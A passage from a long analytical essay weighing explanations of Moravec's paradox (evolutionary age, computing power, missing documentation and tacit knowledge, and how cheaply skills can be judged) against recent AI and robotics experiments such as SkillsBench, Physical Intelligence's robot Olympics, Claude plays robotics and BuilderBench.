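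In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". But the genome can pass on only a tiny part of that record, which changes what his explanation can mean. Moravec had noticed this mismatch by 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the links of all its neurons but a human's is not, and he compared the human brain to a block of marble that learning carves into shape.

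Erdil then estimated how much computation the learning takes. A synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second on average, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one multiplication and one addition. The brain's 100 trillion synapses would therefore perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to one Nvidia H100, a chip AI companies use in very large numbers. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so an upbringing would take 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

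The leading AI systems of 2024 already used as much computation as this or more, according to Erdil, and far more data than any person takes in. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. Since they weren't, the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. Erdil expected these to be the tasks that meet two conditions:

- The skill is old, so natural selection has had time to improve it.
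- Doing it better helped an animal to survive and reproduce, so natural selection had a reason to improve it.

Erdil thought evolution refines a skill only if the skill is old and animals gain enough from being better at it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. Basic communication is old enough, but Erdil thought there was little to gain from communicating well when other animals communicated badly, so evolution hardly improved it until human culture took off. He counted language as new and was therefore not surprised that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

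The argument assumes that evolution still had better designs to find. If it had reached something close to the best possible eye early on, the remaining hundreds of millions of years would have added little. Erdil acknowledged this. He took AI's poor performance on some tasks as a sign that better designs exist, but admitted that it wasn't decisive. The reasoning is a little circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance.

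Erdil also suggested that how much people differ in a skill indicates how much evolution has refined it, even when the skill's history is unknown. Selection tends to remove differences in traits that matter greatly for survival, so nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as somebody else's for genetic reasons, while one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the rest, so they think a skill is easy when everyone has it. Erdil concluded that people rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse. He advised comparing people with similar amounts of training, and treated this variation as one signal among many.

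### One principle, two placements

| Skill | Moravec | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | In the foothills, already within reach | New, so comparatively easy |
| Language | Among the things computers do worst | New, so ahead of robotics |
| Social interaction | On a peak beside locomotion | Basic communication is old, but evolution did little to improve it |
| Seeing and moving | Among the hardest | Among the hardest |

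Moravec and Erdil agree that a skill is hard to copy if it has been useful for a long time, but they disagree about language. The principle doesn't settle which of them is right, because it doesn't define what counts as one skill or when to start measuring its age. Grammar may be recent, but people also use hearing, control of the voice and a sense of what others want when they talk, and those abilities are much older. Erdil also had the advantage of writing two years after ChatGPT appeared, when machines' ability with language was already well known.

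One way to decide between them is to ask how much time selection has had to improve language. Modern humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years. If language is 300,000 years old, that is about 12,000 generations of 25 years. Erdil notes that even a highly valuable trait, such as antibiotic resistance in laboratory bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to predominate. Human populations are very different, but 12,000 generations still leaves room for many successive improvements, and few skills could be more useful to a social animal than speech. Language is much younger than eyesight, but it is hard to argue that evolution has had little effect on it.

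Differences between people, Erdil's clue to how heavily evolution has optimized a skill, only partly predict the order in which machines acquire skills. Nearly every child learns to talk, and most adults manage an ordinary conversation about as well as anyone else, which suggests that evolution has optimized humans heavily for it. Erdil's ranking of chess, language and muscle control matches the order in which machines reached human level, which is the best evidence for his theory. But mathematicians differ enormously in ability, so on this clue alone machines should have mastered difficult mathematics before conversation. Instead, they conversed fluently for some time before they reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Erdil can reply that mathematicians produce much less text to learn from, but that explains the order by the amount of data rather than by evolution.

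Vision is harder for both men to explain. Recognising objects is a very old and plainly useful ability, so machines should have learned it after language. But their performance improved sharply around 2012, a decade before fluent chatbots, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Naming the objects in a photograph is only part of seeing, though, and a robot needs to know much more about an object than its name.

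A more direct measure would compare how much language a child must hear with how much text a machine must read to reach the same level. If evolution gave people an especially good method for learning language, the child should need far less. Erdil says that AI systems in general take in much more data than people do. If the gap is large for language in particular, then language belongs with the skills that evolution improved, as Moravec thought, and machines caught up by reading more.

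### What a small genome can carry

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019), a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued that such help exists. Like Erdil, Zador started from the genome's limited room, but he emphasised how much an animal can do before it has learned anything, while Erdil emphasised how well the brain learns. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. No learning method could work that fast, so the genome must carry rules for wiring the brain that produce much of the behaviour directly.

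Zador thought evolution might also prepare children to learn language. Two regions of the human brain, Wernicke's and Broca's areas, may provide scaffolding that lets a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any particular language. If so, the recent origin of language is misleading, because evolution has given children a considerable head start in learning it.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper from his laboratory, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules could encode a skill. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to generate the large one's connection strengths. The small network had 322 times fewer parameters, but the copy it produced got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for the fully trained network.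 At 1,038-fold compression the untrained copy still scored 79%, where guessing would give 10%. So compact rules can pass on a skill and not just a general layout. But the brain would need compression about a thousand times more severe than 322-fold, and reading digits is a very simple task.

The experiment also counts somewhat against the idea that this compression produces better learners. On a harder set of colour photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but did not learn any faster from there. Rules for recognising digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and training went slightly slower than from scratch. Rules taken from the colour photographs did give an advantage on images of house numbers, but only for the network's early layers. Shuvaev and colleagues used ordinary network training in place of natural selection, so these results don't show what evolution did.

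In 2019, when neural networks could not match a four-year-old at language, reasoning or common sense, Zador also suggested that language and reason might be "relatively easy to achieve, provided that the neural foundation is solid", because modern humans appeared so recently. That foundation was roughly the intelligence of a mouse, which he proposed as a sensible next goal for AI. Developers instead trained networks on text without reaching that goal, and within a few years those networks wrote better than most people. Zador was right that language would be easier than it looked, but it did not require mouse-level intelligence first.

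### Persuasion and planning

Erdil doesn't discuss persuasion, so we have to apply his conditions to it ourselves. Animals have tried to influence one another for a very long time, but persuasion by argument can be no older than language. It surely benefited whoever could do it. Erdil's reason for thinking evolution neglected basic communication doesn't apply very well to persuasion, because a persuasive speaker needs only listeners who understand and keeps the gains himself. Persuasion therefore seems to meet the second condition easily and the first one partly.

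The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough check of the clue about human differences. Despite years of practice, elite debaters moved opinions less than twice as far as randomly chosen online workers did, a much smaller gap than the tenfold differences Erdil mentions for mathematicians. The debaters had not reached a limit on how far opinions can move, since the models moved them further. By this clue, persuasion should be one of the later skills machines acquire, but it came early, even allowing for the models' advantage in speed.

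A defender of Erdil could say that typing facts about public policy to a stranger is a modern skill, and that machines have yet to be tested on the ancient part of persuasion, which works through faces, voices and trust. That may well be right, but the theory fit the result only after somebody divided persuasion into a new part and an old part.

Planning also divides into an old kind and a recent kind. Moravec credited killer whales with a talent for making plans, and retold a story of working elephants that stuffed mud into the bells on their necks before raiding a plantation for bananas at night. In Moravec's 1991 timetable, the robots that might be as clever as monkeys would rehearse a recipe in simulation until they stopped hitting their elbows on the kitchen cupboard. Planning of this kind is probably tens of millions of years old, or evolved several times, and animals that do it well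 eat better. Both conditions hold, so it should be hard for machines. Writing project plans and running large companies are recent. Erdil describes large-scale management as a very new skill that people are particularly bad at, and expects AI to take over substantial parts of it fairly early.

The evolutionary theory implies that machines will draft plans well before they can adapt them to changing circumstances. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 behaved in a similar way, often keeping to an old plan after a chat message had changed the rules. This is probably the closest match between the theory and how agents have behaved. But the same agents also forgot file formats they had read in their instructions, and remembering a file format is not an evolutionarily old skill. Task length would account for both failures without an evolutionary explanation.

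### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions Moravec's view that abstract thought is easy to mechanise because it evolved recently. He accepts that it may be recent but notes that it builds on abilities animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without those older abilities.

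Moravec's examples of reasoning programs included STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out problems such as how to stack blocks. Programs like it do well in closed domains such as chess, where somebody can write down all the rules in advance, but break quickly elsewhere. IBM's Watson also did well in narrow demonstrations and then failed in real settings. Reasoning about the open world requires common sense, which Moravec himself listed among the hard things. If this is right, the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for machines was only ever true of games and puzzles.

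Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it, and in 1991 he joked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He doubted that writing down the missing knowledge would be enough. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he thought that Cyc, a long-running project to record common sense by hand, would capture broad verbal knowledge but still lack any visual, auditory or tactile understanding.

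Language models pose a problem for both Moravec and Narayanan. They picked up a good deal of common sense from text, with no body or evolutionary past, and can discuss almost any subject sensibly. That makes it harder to argue that reasoning needs everything that underlies it in an animal brain. Narayanan can fairly reply that discussing a subject is different from doing the work, and the GDPx test, in which every model scored zero in law, supports him. He suspects that the real limits on reasoning are a lack of quick, reliable feedback and of knowledge about the world. These limits affect people too, and neither depends on a skill's evolutionary age.

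### The computational defence

Moravec's other explanation accounts for language better than evolutionary age does. In 1978 he classed language as hard for machines because the brain devotes a great deal of tissue to it, and a machine would need comparable processing power.

In 1998 Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain, starting from the retina. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Erdil's estimate, based on counting synapses, gives a range that starts at the same number. The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few per cent of that speed. Moravec expected the necessary power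 to become cheap in the 2020s.

Moravec also thought progress with language had already followed increases in computer speed. Programs that could read most printed text using hand-coded rules appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions a second. At ten times that speed, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx II understood continuous speech with a vocabulary of several thousand words, after learning from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

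Fluent chatbots then arrived in the early 2020s, on computers of about the power Moravec had specified. Programs proved theorems on the computers of 1956, but holding a conversation took machines many millions of times faster, so in that sense he was right to call language hard. The essayist Gwern, who prepared *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) with the help of language models, wanted to ask him whether such systems confirm his views on computing power or are something different.

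Moravec was right about the amount of computing involved, but that does not explain the order in which machines acquired skills. In 1978 he estimated that the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain. By his own reasoning, a computer as powerful as a whole brain should have plenty of capacity for seeing, and should control a pair of hands as well as it holds a conversation. Part of the difference may be practical, since a chatbot can run in a data centre while a robot has to react at once and often carries its own computer. Robots also have far less training data than language models. People have been writing things down for thousands of years, but there is no comparable store of recorded hand movements. Erdil expects machines to acquire a skill earlier when they can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

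## Does it depend on which skills are written down?

Language models learn mostly from text, so they should do well at skills people have written a lot about and badly at skills people use without writing about them. This explanation needs no assumptions about evolution. Seeing may be hundreds of millions of years old and filing expenses less than a century old, but only the amount written about each skill would matter.

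People can write down the rules for doing something, as in a recipe, or leave written examples of the thing itself, as in a collection of speeches. The older form of this explanation was about rules, but language models have shown that a machine can manage without them if it has enough examples.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motorcar. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the MIT economist Autor (2014) gave the name Polanyi's paradox to the problem this creates for automation. He pointed out that a programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing a program to do it. This is possible for a payroll but much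 harder for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognising a species of bird at a glance, because people do these things without knowing how they do them.

Autor thought Moravec's paradox and Polanyi's paradox described the same phenomenon, but he preferred Polanyi's version because it also explains why some tasks are easy for computers. People invented logic and arithmetic to solve formal problems, so they already knew the rules. Sight, movement, common sense and spoken language evolved, so a programmer has to work out how they operate before writing down any rules.

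However, Autor's list of tacit skills fits language models badly. It included writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis, and he and two colleagues had earlier put persuasion among the tasks hardest to computerise. By 2026 models were persuading people more effectively than champion debaters, although nobody had discovered the rules of persuasion. Autor had seen how this might happen, writing in 2014 that computer scientists were trying to get round Polanyi's paradox by building machines that infer the unstated rules from human examples.

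The remaining version of the claim is that text gives models complete examples of some skills but not others. A persuasive paragraph is made of words, so every published one is a complete example for a model to learn from. The sentence "she cracked the egg on the rim of the bowl" is not a complete example of cracking an egg, because it leaves out how hard she hit it and what her fingers did next.

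### What the web leaves out

Su used a similar argument to explain why agents were struggling with computers in 2025. He called the contents of the internet "lossy compressions of cognition", meaning that people publish the finished product and leave out the work. A model can read many research papers, but they omit most of the abandoned ideas and failed experiments behind them. Similarly, the web has plenty of blank expenses forms, and perhaps some completed ones, but hardly any record of somebody searching an inbox for a missing receipt.

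Su's other main reason was that every website and program has its own rules. A task is called an "issue" on GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. Some shops make customers log in before they pay, and others take payment first. One site checks the postcode as soon as the customer types it, while another waits until the end. The screen shows only part of how a program works, so an agent has to infer the rest, such as which boxes it must fill in before a button will work.

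Some know-how is also private. People who order groceries know which brands they like and when they would settle for a cheaper one. Employees know whose approval they need for a purchase. Much of this could be written in a sentence or two, but nobody outside the household or company would want to read it.

Su's examples therefore include several kinds of missing knowledge, which need different remedies. If the knowledge is private or too obvious to mention, somebody can tell the agent. If people can't put it into words, the agent needs demonstrations or practice. Su called the difficulty of Amazon's cloud-computing service an extreme example of tacit knowledge, because its hundreds of tools combine into thousands of workflows, and professionals typically need months of training to earn a certificate. But a certificate implies a syllabus, so somebody must have written much of this knowledge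 down. The service seems difficult because there is so much to know and because it is hard to find the right part for a particular job.

### Giving agents the missing instructions

If agents fail because nobody wrote the know-how down, writing it down should help them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guides, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with templates or small programs. (Developers call these folders skills.) The guides were allowed to teach a method for a class of problems but not to contain the answer to the task at hand. The researchers gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. They tried 18 combinations of model and supporting software, with and without the guides, and a program checked the results.

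The guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains also varied a good deal by field:

| Field | Success without guides | Success with guides | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
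| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues attributed the pattern to pretraining. Models have already read a great deal about software and mathematics, so a guide adds little, whereas specialised procedures in scientific signal processing or security analysis are rarer in the training text. This fits the documentation explanation, but the researchers did not measure how much text about each field the models had read, and each field had only 5 to 16 tasks. The pattern is less clear in the last column of the table, which allows for the different starting points, because finance gained no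 more than software and mathematics. Office work, the field closest to what Su was describing, gained only 12.6 points.

The average gain is probably also larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the guides made no measurable difference. Even with expert instructions available, agents failed about half of their attempts, so missing know-how was only part of the problem.

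The researchers also had agents write their own guides before starting. On the three combinations they tested, this lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no guide. In some cases the models did not know the procedures, and their guides contained confident mistakes. In others, the agent never opened the guide it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task.

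Guides helped much less in a test limited to software. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, used a model to write ten programming tasks to suit each of 98 publicly available guides. Four combinations of model and software attempted every task with and without its guide. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the guides and 76.9% with them, and 92 of the 98 guides had no detectable effect. The models may already have learned from the web what the guides taught. The guides may also have been worse than the ones Li and colleagues selected, and a test with ten tasks per guide will miss small effects.

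The most useful guide in that study raised scores by 17.7 points. It described a particular library for handling configuration files, which the agents were expected to use. Without the guide, agents in half of the attempts never added the library and wrote their own code instead. They had the programming skill but didn't know a local convention, much like the unwritten rules that Su described. The most harmful guide lowered scores by 17 points because agents copied its templates even where the task instructions called for something else.

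### Teaching robots by demonstration

Written guides help only with knowledge that people can put into words. Moravec's original examples were seeing and moving, which people mostly can't explain in words, so a test of the data explanation on those skills has to supply recordings of the skills being performed.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household challenges for robots, which he demonstrated himself. It has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and the tasks include using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. Holson argued that folding laundry happened to suit existing techniques and that generally useful robots would need new ones. His list is a better test than most robot videos because the company that attempted it had not chosen the tasks.

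That company was Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how it adapted its latest model to the challenges that December. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces arm movements. The company had already trained it on a wide range of robot tasks, and then trained it further on each new one, most of which needed less than nine hours of data. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and the model learns to do the same.

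The robots completed the gold task in three events (a self-closing door, the key and the greasy pan) and the silver task in the other two. The company said its gripper made the remaining gold tasks physically impossible because it was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. On average the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the task.

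Physical Intelligence also gave the new task data to a model that could interpret images and text but had never trained on robots. It failed every task and got 9% of the way on average. With the same small amount of practice, general experience of moving robots raised the success rate from zero to about half.

Physical Intelligence concluded that one can see Moravec's paradox as "a statement about the challenges of data sparsity". People don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everybody already knows how and nobody could explain it. With no text to learn from, engineers had to program the skill by hand, and they did it badly. The company also thinks these skills are unconscious because of evolution, which would partly explain why nobody wrote them down. This view is compatible with Moravec's evolutionary explanation but more optimistic, because a company can collect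 the missing data by recording demonstrations.

These results call for caution because Physical Intelligence sells this approach, built the model and ran the tests itself. The comparison was also rather easy to win, since few people would expect nine hours of practice to be enough for a model that had never moved anything. A harder test would have given that model far more practice on each task. A 52% success rate is also far too low for a robot to do the washing-up unsupervised.

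Holson, who had no obvious reason to flatter the company, told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. The company finished 11 of the 15 within months. He had assumed that using a key or spreading peanut butter would need a sense of touch, but the robots did both using only cameras. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing, and the model can judge the force from that. More demonstrations were enough for tasks that Holson thought would require new sensors, which is fairly strong support for the data explanation.

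He also doubted that the robots would cope with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He thinks each step towards general ability needs about ten times as much data. If that is right, recording demonstrations will fill the gap only slowly, and we can infer little about the cost of a reliable robot from the low cost of the December tests. Even so, he shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

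In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson followed up with a harder set of tasks, including separating an egg yolk and putting on a duvet cover. Readers had suspected that the robots were only waving the sponge about, so the new cleaning task requires the robot to leave no trace of ketchup. He also listed four versions of the original tasks that were still open. In one, the robot has to turn a key using only the hand that receives it, whereas Physical Intelligence's robot had picked its key up from a table. Holson judged that robots now had roughly the dexterity of a three-year-old, while Moravec's comparison was with a one-year-old.

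### The same models with different controls

The test by Physical Intelligence compared different models. An Anthropic team did something closer to a direct test by giving the same language models several ways to control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tried 12 models from five companies on simulated robots, from a balancing pendulum to a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robotic arm. The main ways of controlling them were:

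- **Direct control:** the model chooses each force or movement itself, as a set of numbers.
- **Code:** the model writes a Python program that reads the sensors and moves the robot.
- **Training:** the model designs the training for a small neural network, which then moves the robot.
- **Supervision:** an existing trained controller moves the robot, and the model gives it instructions or corrects it.

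Models are trained on an enormous amount of Python and very few motor commands. If the documentation explanation is right, they should do much better when they can work in code.

This is roughly what happened on the four-legged robot. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote programs that balanced it about as well as those from the best Claude models, but did far worse when they set the motors themselves. The models also did poorly when they controlled the arm directly. They succeeded at kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, between 0% and 5.5% of the time, although newer models reached and grasped the objects more often. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. The overall score, which averages results across most of the robots and ways of controlling them, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

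Supervising the existing controller worked much better than controlling the arm directly, because the controller had already learned from robot movements. On familiar tasks, the controller did better alone than under any language model, and the models often overrode its good suggestions. Berman and colleagues then tried three new tasks that the controller could not complete alone. The strongest models helped with these, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. So the language models' general knowledge was useful on unfamiliar tasks, but the skill in moving came mostly from data about movement.

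Two things complicate this result, and speed is the more obvious. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and a model manages fewer than one. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models worked out their next move, so slow responses can't explain why the humanoid stayed on the floor. The pauses also make the models look better than they would on a real legged robot, where they would fail outright because they are too slow, regardless of their training data. The researchers did not pause the simulation for the arm, since it stays upright while it waits, so delays may account for some of its failures.

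Vision is a bigger complication. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could move over the arm's camera picture to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. With this tool, and no new practice at moving, Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. It had mostly been misjudging where things were. A compass reading helped in the same way when models steered the four-legged robot. The lack of text about movement therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people also judge distances constantly and seldom describe how.

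Some real-world failures closely resembled those Moravec had in mind. The researchers asked several models to steer a four-legged robot towards a table marked with a blue X. One of them, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. No model steered the robot around a full loop of the office corridors.

The ways of controlling a robot also differ in how many decisions the model has to get right. A model supervising a controller can accept most of its suggestions, while a model moving the arm itself may have to issue hundreds of precise commands in a row. The advantage of code and supervision could therefore come partly from giving the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

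### Building with blocks

Another experiment, *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025), removed most of the need to see and control movement, and still found large failures. Language models had to build structures from cubes with a simulated robot arm. They received the position of every cube as text and had ready-made commands for picking up a cube and putting it down. The tasks that the researchers classed as easy needed only a series of these commands, and the hard ones needed some insight into physics or geometry.

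In results from March 2026, the best kind of agent, which made three attempts at each task and kept notes between them, completed over 90% of the easy tasks. The best single agent solved two of the 27 hard tasks, and nearly all the others solved none.

One hard task is to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, in a T shape. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube has to be 2 cm from the middle of the lower one. That puts it exactly above the lower cube's edge, and the upper cube topples. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle, far enough to support both upper cubes. Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to place an upper cube on the unturned base, then concluded that the structure was unstable and that two cubes out of three was the best possible result.

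In another task, the goal was to have two stacked cubes in mid-air, which the arm can do by picking up both at once. Opus 4.6 suggested in its notes that an invisible platform might be holding up the target, although its first attempt had already shown otherwise.

If the documentation explanation is only about facts, it has trouble here, because textbooks cover balance and centres of mass thoroughly and the models can explain them. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach suggested in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* that the agents lacked exploration. The agents went straight for whatever seemed most likely to finish the task and hardly ever tried something just to see what would happen. This resembles Su's point about finished products, since people publish the solution to a puzzle far more often than the trial and error that led to it.

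The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly thin. The researchers based it on the agents' notes and on watching their attempts, with one run per task. They considered the objection that models may struggle to picture a scene from a table of coordinates, and answered that agents had solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes. But an agent can do many of those tasks by copying the target positions into its commands, which takes little understanding of space. The researchers also gave no scores for people working from the same text. And Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models improved a good deal from one attempt to the next at simple balancing tasks, so models can learn something by trying, at least when each failure gives them clear feedback.

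### Manuals, code and law

The documentation explanation does not easily account for computer use. The web has help pages and step-by-step tutorials for almost every popular program, yet agents failed most of the short OSWorld tasks in 2024. Su's argument partly explains this. A tutorial may say to click "Save", but not where the button will be on a particular screen or what to do if a banner is covering it. Similarly, hardly any Wordle guide would mention that the player must delete a rejected word, the step Claude missed.

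However, this doesn't explain why agents lost track of their written instructions on OSWorld 2.0, since those instructions contained the knowledge they needed. It also doesn't easily explain the rapid improvement on the original OSWorld tasks, since people probably hadn't suddenly begun to publish detailed accounts of where they click. Developers presumably supplied what was missing through further training. The amount of text about a skill may therefore predict a model's ability after pretraining better than it predicts how quickly developers can improve that ability.

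Code fits the explanation much better. A program is text that does something when a computer runs it, so a model that writes code well can already act through it. Programmers also record their work unusually thoroughly, in bug reports, tests and successive versions of the same file, so less of the process goes unrecorded than in most jobs. But a computer can also check code automatically, which is the usual explanation for models' rapid progress in coding under machine-checked training. Because code is both well documented and easy to check, models' success with it can't show which mattered more.

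Law separates these explanations a little better. Courts and legislatures publish vast amounts of text, but no program can tell whether a legal argument is good. If plenty of text were enough, models should do well at legal work, yet law was one of their worst fields on GDPx. Perhaps this is because published judgments leave out the weeks of research and drafting behind them, but that explanation depends on how much of the working process people record in each field, which neither Su nor the researchers who ran these experiments measured.

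## Does it depend on which skills are cheap to judge?

After pretraining, developers improve a model mostly by scoring its attempts, so skills that are easy to score should improve first. Moravec didn't make this idea part of his claim, though people often attach it to his paradox. Neither his evolutionary explanation, which Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nor his argument about computing power depends on how people judge a machine's performance.

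The phrase "cheap to judge" also combines two claims that make different predictions:

- **Human judging:** skills whose results a person can judge at a glance arrive first. This favours fluent, polite and persuasive text.
- **Machine checking:** skills whose results a program can check arrive first. This favours mathematics and code.

Software can check every line of a long proof that few people could follow, provided somebody has written the proof in a formal language. No program can determine which of two poems is better, though almost anyone can say which they prefer. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, developers turn to people's preferences when there is no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

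### What a rating costs

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 ratings, each from one person, and pays raters $30 an hour. If each rating means comparing two short answers for 30 seconds, the work takes about 833 hours and costs $25,000. If each rating takes an hour, because the rater has to read a legal brief or check an expenses claim against its receipts, the work takes 100,000 hours, or 50 people working full time for a year, and costs $3 million. The real difference would be larger, since people who can judge a legal brief charge more than $30 an hour.

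Using a program to judge is far cheaper than using either. If a test suite takes ten seconds to run, 100,000 runs take about 278 hours of machine time, and a thousand machines can finish them in about 17 minutes.

Developers make human ratings go further in two ways. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each question, according to the lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). Ranking nine answers settles 36 comparisons between pairs. The other way is the rating model that imitates the raters. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

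P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

The rating model also learns the raters' biases. If raters tend to prefer longer or more polite answers, it will score such answers higher. Raters also often disagree with each other. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same data annotated several times to find out whether the cause of the disagreement was the examples, the raters or the way the task was set.

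A more serious problem is that raters can't reward what they don't notice. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes the same problem with things people buy. It predicts that most products, if investigated closely, would turn out to have faults that buyers would gladly have paid to remove. Buyers don't notice these faults in the shop, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. According to the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks such cases are rare. If the essay is right, human raters favour text that looks good after 30 seconds, even if an hour's reading would reveal its faults.

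### Wei's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, set out the case for machine checking in July 2025. He started from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. His "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He gave five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

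1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only to pass or fail them.

Wei's reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps and each step provides plenty of information about what worked. The last condition, a graded score, matters less than the others because a developer can get one by averaging passes and failures over many examples.

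Developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer to a competition mathematics problem is hard to check from scratch but trivial to check with the answer key. Reading somebody else's code for mistakes is tedious, but good test cases find many of them at once. This preparation costs money because experts have to write the questions and answers. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang points out that the newest training methods still need this expert work, and quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which supplies training data, expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025.

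Wei later renamed the law a "rule". The revised text, which NOTA6 (2026) reprinted on a Chinese technical blog in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, also extends it to physical problems. For example, AI should eventually find the best catalyst for a chemical reaction if somebody builds a system that can test many candidates quickly. Wei explained that the rule does not predict how long AI will take to solve a problem.

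This makes the rule difficult to test. If AI fails for years at a task that is easy to check, a defender can say that the task can't be solved or that not enough time has passed. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore show that AI does well at checkable tasks, but not that it does worse at others, since hardly anyone has measured those.

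Wei gives essays as an example of something that can take longer to check than to write, because somebody has to look up every fact. Yet essays were among the first things chatbots did well. Machine checking can't explain this, so the explanation must be either the amount of text in pretraining or the human ratings that came after it.

### Karpathy's three requirements

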